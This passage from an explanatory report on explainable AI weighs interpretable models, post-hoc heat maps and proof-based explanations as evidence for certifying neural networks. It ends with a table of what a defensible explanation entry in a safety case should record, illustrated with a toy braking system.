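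Rudin's argument applies to a simple copy of a whole model, but not to every local explanation. In the toy system, the formula 3·x1 + x2 − 2 is exactly right wherever both units are on, yet it could not replace the network because it is wrong elsewhere. The practical argument for interpretable models is harder to answer, since an assessor can check the model itself without trusting a second method. Jia and colleagues agree that an interpretable model is preferable when it performs about as well, but they chose the network for its higher AUC. That comparison may overstate how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model. Their random forest scored 0.748, below the single decision tree at 0.808, which is unusual and suggests that they could have tuned the alternatives better.

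Supporters of post-hoc explanations reply that testing alone is not enough either. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compare explaining a network to inspecting a structure. A network can pass every test by using an accidental pattern, and an explanation may reveal this before the network fails in an unusual situation. They want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", although they offer no data and warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding. The false alarms found by Adebayo and colleagues are a serious objection to using heat maps as proof of good behaviour. False alarms matter less when engineers use the maps to look for faults, because engineers can test each suspicion directly and discard the wrong ones.

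The strictest position is to accept only explanations with a proof. The main advantage is that the certifier doesn't have to assume the explanation is correct, because an independent program can check the proof. However, proofs cover narrow statements and become slow or unreadable for large image networks. For example, no verifier can prove that a car braked for a pedestrian unless someone first defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

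Some claims, though, are easy to prove. Gender and ethnicity have only a few possible values in the ventilator data, so Jia and colleagues could have run the network on every combination of the two for each patient, with the other features fixed. This would have proved for which patients, if any, the decision depended on gender or ethnicity, and it would have been much stronger evidence than an average score near zero. A developer who can prove the exact claim this easily has little excuse for submitting a heat map instead.

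### What a defensible evidence item records

Earlier sections listed the settings that an assessor needs to recompute an explanation. As evidence in a safety case, an explanation also needs a precise claim, a result that would have counted against the claim, and a statement of what it leaves open. For the toy system, a complete item could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At (2, 1), no reading from the second sensor could have stopped the system from braking |
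| Place in the argument | Supports the claim that a fault in the second sensor did not cause this braking decision |
| Network and input | Identifier of the exact weights file; unrounded readings |
| Method and settings | Verifier and version; x1 fixed at 2, x2 free from 0 to 2 |
| Condition for failure, set in advance | Any x2 in this range for which f is 3 or less |
| Result | Lowest f is 4, at x2 = 0 |
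| Independent check | The assessor repeats the proof with another verifier |
| Other attempts | Every other method, range and setting that the developer tried, with the results |
| Not covered | Other inputs, readings outside the range, and whether braking was the right decision |
| Valid until | Any change to the weights, the sensors or the way the software processes their readings |

If the item contains an attribution instead of a proof, the developer should replace the verifier's result with the contributions and add a faithfulness test on the same input, fixing the replacement values and the pass mark before running the test. The developer should also report how much the contributions change when the input varies within the sensors' normal error.

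The developer and the assessor also need a rule for choosing which decisions to explain, such as explaining every braking event on an agreed test route. Otherwise the developer could explain a thousand decisions and submit the ten that look best.
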